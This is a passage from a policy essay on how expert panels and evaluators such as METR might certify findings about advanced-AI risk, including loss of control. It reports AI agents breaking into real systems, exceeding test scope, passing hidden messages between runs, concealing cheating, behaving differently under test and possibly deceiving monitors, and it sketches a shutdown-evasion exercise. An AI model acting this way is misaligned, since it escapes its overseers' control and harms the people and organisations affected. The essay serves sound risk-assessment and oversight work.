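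The complaint is fair about loss of control but much less fair about the economy. The September brief went a little further towards what Tucker and colleagues wanted. It acknowledged that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and concluded that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". But it did so in one sentence, which was too short to give the reasoning behind each view that Tucker and colleagues had also asked for.

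They also asked about independence from governments, because the preliminary report did not make clear whether states could filter its findings. The FAQ states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. However, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and has policy aims of its own. Governments had hoped to draw on a wider group of UN bodies, and staff from two others do take part. Tucker and colleagues want the office to be formally separated from the scientific work.

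Their criticism of the panel's evidence is harder to answer. The panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share. Yet it relies on companies, and on groups that work closely with them, for many of its claims about what AI can do. In its defence, only the developers can know some facts, such as how much of their new code AI writes, which the panel gives as 75%. The panel could still state beside each important figure who produced it and whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

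Some of the panel's members and donors also have ties to the industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended letting up to three specialists with industry ties join each working group and otherwise confining companies to an advisory council. The case for including these specialists is the same as for the engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel, but an AI company has less to gain from a finding that its products are unsafe than those engineers' employers did.

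The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune. The preliminary report names them but gives no amounts or conditions. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the conservative site BizPac Review in *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026). So one of the panel's donors has invested in a company whose models the panel assesses. Four days after the September brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

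Tucker and colleagues stress that their findings are not evidence that donors control the panel. As its main safeguard, the panel requires members to disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. This would reassure outsiders more if they could read the disclosures.

The critics also think the preliminary report gives too much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophes, and too little to the everyday harms of systems already in use. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report's contents only partly support this criticism. Two of the eight sections that set out the main evidence deal mostly with advanced capabilities and agents, while others cover the concentration of power in a few companies, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The choice of subject for the panel's first brief is better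 evidence for the critics' view. The panel has not explained how it ranks topics.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson discussed that brief in October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They argue that OpenAI's agents did what their designers had set them up to do. They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaving the rules weak. They also argue that the panel presents the company's carelessness as a mystery inside the model, and that existing liability law is reason enough to act.

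Critics also object to the brief's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* finds a similar problem in the preliminary report's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to human-defined objectives, whereas the panel's describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who build them.

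The two accounts of the incident are closer than this quarrel suggests. The panel's press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training and access. The brief also discusses liability, but says courts would struggle to establish causation, define reasonable care and deal with losses too large for one company to pay. A court could make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face without learning whether the next generation of agents will respect its limits. Whether they will is a scientific question, and the panel was right to take it up. The critics are right that readers who think of the agents as escaping prisoners may forget to ask who made the escape possible.

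### Agreement on what to study

Researchers who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on what they need to find out. In May 2026 Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It lists the research problems that the participants consider most urgent. The first version, from 2025, grouped the problems under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them once they are in use. The 2026 version reflects that autonomous agents have become more capable and more widely used, and that misuse has grown.

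The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for AI safety research. Despite its name, it does not certify any finding about risk, which makes agreement easier to reach. The list can help a government decide which research to fund, but it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that experts agree AI is dangerous.

### The two panels side by side

The Safety Report goes through much more review, and the UN AI Panel has the wider mandate. If both reach the same conclusion, that is weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be. They review much the same literature, and besides Bengio, UN AI Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN AI Panel's next annual report is due in time for a conference in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews its wider agreement on digital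 policy.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit; now covers emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | From General Assembly resolution 79/325; covers opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authorship | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed, with two co-chairs |
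| Approval | None by governments; the chair has ultimate responsibility | None by governments or the UN; rests on the members' "broad consensus" |
| Review | Outside specialists, senior advisers, companies, civil society, and nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The resolution requires none; members may consult outside experts informally |
| Dissent | The text describes the range of expert opinion; contributors need not endorse all of it | The mandate is to document disagreement; the resolution has no rule for recording members' own |
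| Pace | Roughly yearly, with two short updates between the first two editions | Yearly, with briefs when needed; first report within four months of the first meeting |

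## Obstacles to an agreed finding on advanced AI, and proposed remedies

The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report rely on AI companies for much of their information about the most capable systems, and neither can make a company share its internal records. Even with full access, they would have to assess models that companies replace every few months and catastrophes that have never happened. Experts also disagree about what would count as evidence of such a danger.

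### Evidence inside the companies

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It said the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm. It thought that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds.

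Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, which tests AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

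A finding that AI models are too weak to cause a catastrophe holds only until somebody builds a stronger model, unlike the 1964 finding on cigarettes, which holds for as long as people smoke them.

METR had also accepted an earlier Anthropic conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed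 would have thought the argument had passed review.

In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team access to its systems much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

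Giving evaluators more access has not led to more public evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19 had a worse problem, because they never saw the withheld records.

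Giving outside evaluators access can improve the evidence even before they read it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three incidents in which the models broke into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, while gathering transcripts for METR, found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident.

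Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This problem is harder to solve by choosing different people. Guaranteed access would require a law, which would also cover companies less willing to let evaluators in.

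Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She says companies would then learn from each other's safety methods, outside scientists could join the discussion, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Scientists would still have to trust METR not to lie, but would not have to trust its judgment on hard questions. She admits that such transparency has limits. METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but not its prompts or code.

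### Assessments that go out of date

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an evidence challenge, often called the "evidence dilemma". Governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait for it to become clear, they may lose the chance to prevent harm. If they act early, they may impose costly rules against a danger that never appears, or rules that fail to address the real one.

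CFCs posed a similar dilemma because they stay in the air for decades, but the chemicals did not change while scientists studied them. By contrast, Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and February 2026, about one every three months. At that rate, a panel that reports once a year would typically have three or four new versions to assess between editions. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. Even METR's reviews, which cover a single company, have come out months after the models they discuss.

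| Anthropic's report | Main models | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | October and November 2026 |

One remedy is to assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of assessing each model at its release. METR (2026) thinks this approach is more promising. Employees may use a powerful model for months before the public can, and it could do harm in that time. METR piloted the approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, studying the agents they used internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) gives the results.

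Frequent assessments also need tests hard enough to measure each new model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the score no longer shows how much better the next model is, and writing longer tasks takes time.

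Incident reports can arrive much sooner than a full assessment. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would report incidents, and METR's president discussed how to anticipate them in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). A voluntary system depends on companies noticing what happened. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. A reporting rule would therefore have to require companies to search their records as well as disclose what they happen to find.

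### Estimating what has never happened

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that worries these experts most, and a clean record of that length is weak evidence. If *n* independent trials have all passed without a disaster, the highest chance of disaster per trial that the record leaves open, at the usual 95% level, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten generations of models, that comes to about 26% per generation. Even this figure assumes that the next generation will resemble the last ten, which is the point in dispute.

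Lesser incidents are common enough to count, but their rate depends on the denominator. When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, it found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The first search covered transcripts where Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and the rate was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, and the incidents differed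 in severity.

Engineers had a similar problem with nuclear reactors. In 1975 an American study started from a possible disaster and worked backwards to the failures of parts and people that could combine to cause it. The engineers could estimate how often each part failed, then combine the probabilities to estimate the chance of the disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI model operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

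The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two ways of adapting the method. The first traces scenarios step by step from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and severe each path is. The second helps set limits on acceptable risk by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

Links between failures can matter more than the estimated chance of each failure. Suppose a rogue agent must get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, the agent gets past all three once in a thousand attempts. If an agent that beats the first safeguard has an even chance against each of the next two, it succeeds 2.5% of the time, or 25 times as often. A model clever enough to deceive one monitor may well deceive another, so it is risky to assume that safeguards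 fail independently.

Most of the numbers in such a model would still come from experts, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get. They set out to clarify which of their open questions need more data, which reflect disagreements about concepts and which need new institutions, but they do not answer them. They also call for independent evaluation and for tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of the evidence. This work is already urgent for regulators, because the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. The code does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on a definition.

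A risk model is useful even before anyone trusts its final estimate. If two experts use the same model and reach 1% and 20%, they can see which step they disagree on and look for evidence about it.

### What would count as evidence

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Researchers also disagree about what to infer from good behaviour in ordinary use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

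Some of this disagreement is about likelihoods. Suppose two experts agree that a safe model would behave well 95% of the time. If the first thinks a dangerous model would behave well 90% of the time, because it would have reason to, then good behaviour multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.06. If the second thinks a dangerous model would behave well just 10% of the time, the same observation multiplies the odds by 9.5. Their disagreement could therefore grow even if they watched the same model for a year.

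Bad behaviour is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the break-ins and the British incident on poor operational security and on two faults in the company's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Readers who give most weight to poor security will want better network controls, while those who give most weight to the models' faults will doubt that controls are enough. Access to redacted evidence does not remove the problem. METR found that much of this evidence in its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

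Bommasani thinks that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, could lead researchers towards agreement. His model is the IPCC, whose experts meet repeatedly and seek reasoned agreement instead of voting. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and already runs an online reviewing system that could include those unable to travel. He thinks the government AI summits are too political for this work. The American vice president spoke about threats to humanity at the 2023 summit, and her successor said at the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

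NeurIPS also has a serious conflict of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry supplies much of its funding, many of its attendees and some of its leaders, but thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts in reviewing papers. That is too hopeful, because sponsors are harder to replace than a reviewer who works with a paper's author. Many attendees may also know little about safety research, if Field's survey is a guide. A conference has no more right than the UN AI Panel to see a company's records.

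Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment it. Now that the UN panel exists, his warning applies to his own proposal. NeurIPS would probably do more good by agreeing on standards of evidence, such as what a convincing test of an agent must include, and leaving findings about risk to the panel.

Experts can also agree in advance which observations would change their finding. Companies already do something similar when they set warning thresholds for their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report. The change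 may have been justified, but outsiders have little reason to rely on the result when the same company writes the threshold, revises it and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

### A worked example for loss of control

The claim that advanced AI could escape human control is too vague to certify, because almost any event fits it. A body that wanted a finding it could check might start with the narrower claim that, on a stated date, no AI agent at a leading company could keep running for 24 hours after the company tried to shut it down. Nobody has certified such a claim. It covers only whether people can stop a system, not whether they can direct or constrain it.

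Some evidence supports the claim. People stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models had limited capabilities as of July, and Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse than the four break-ins. But none of this evidence comes from a test of whether a company can shut down an agent that is trying to avoid being shut down.

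The evidence against the claim is also indirect. OpenAI's agents passed messages between supposedly separate test runs and tried to hide their cheating, and both skills would help an agent evade a shutdown. Anthropic did not know at first that some of its own test runs had reached the internet. In its *Risk Report*, the company says its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities could appear suddenly as models grow. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes that reasoning less useful for spotting a plan. On balance, the claim looks probably true of the models METR reviewed, but nobody has tried hard enough to refute it.

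Outside evaluators could supply the missing test by starting agents inside a company's systems, under close control, with instructions to stay running. The company's staff would know that an exercise might happen but not when, and would have to find and stop every agent within 24 hours. Even one agent still running after that would overturn the finding. If staff stopped all of 30 agents, the formula for clean records would put the highest plausible failure rate at about 10%. If they stopped all of 300, it would be about 1%. These figures would apply only to agents like the ones in the exercise. A model that hid without being told to might be harder to catch, just as an ice-sheet expert who does well on seed questions may do badly on questions about an unprecedented collapse.

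Experts, including those who expect the company to fail, would have to accept these terms before the exercise. Evhub could accept a successful result and still worry about later models, because the finding would cover only the models tested.

No existing body is well placed to certify the result. METR has the skills and some of the access, but no public mandate. The UN AI Panel does have a mandate, but it has no right to enter a company. Evaluators such as METR could run the exercise under guaranteed access and sign a statement of what happened. The panel could then judge whether the result supports the claim and publish any dissent. The finding should lapse after six months, or sooner if a company starts using a more capable model.

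### Acting early and certifying early

Some people think that governments and companies should act without waiting for an agreed finding. Cotra writes that recent incidents and the speed of progress have persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that loss of control is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which they could do without an expert panel's permission.

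Their case does not depend on experts agreeing about the size of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the chance *p* of a harm of size *H*. It is worth taking, on average, if

$$e\,p\,H > C$$

A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth is worth taking if that chance was above 1% to begin with. Experts who put the chance at 2% and at 20% would therefore both recommend the precaution, but one who put it at 0.1% would not. The same reasoning gives much weaker support for a long halt to AI development, because the losses from a halt would include delayed medical and scientific advances, and experts disagree about those as well.

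Others worry about certifying too much too soon. Cotra supports outside audits but thinks talk of verifying companies' safety claims puts "the cart before the horse", because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, then develop shared standards from it.

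Certifying a finding too early could do lasting damage. If a recognised body approved a weak test, regulators might write it into law and companies would train models to pass it. Researchers with a better test would then have to displace an official one. WHO's advice on COVID-19 was guided by a five-micrometre boundary between droplets and floating particles that the physics did not support. A mistaken finding of danger could last just as long, because officials who had built rules on it would be reluctant to admit the error.

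The two positions are compatible in practice, since a government can require incident reports and guarantee evaluators access without certifying how dangerous AI is. Those measures would also produce evidence that a later finding needs. The positions are harder to reconcile on expensive measures, such as a long pause. A government that imposes one will want a recognised body to say that the danger justifies it, and may press for that finding before there is enough evidence.
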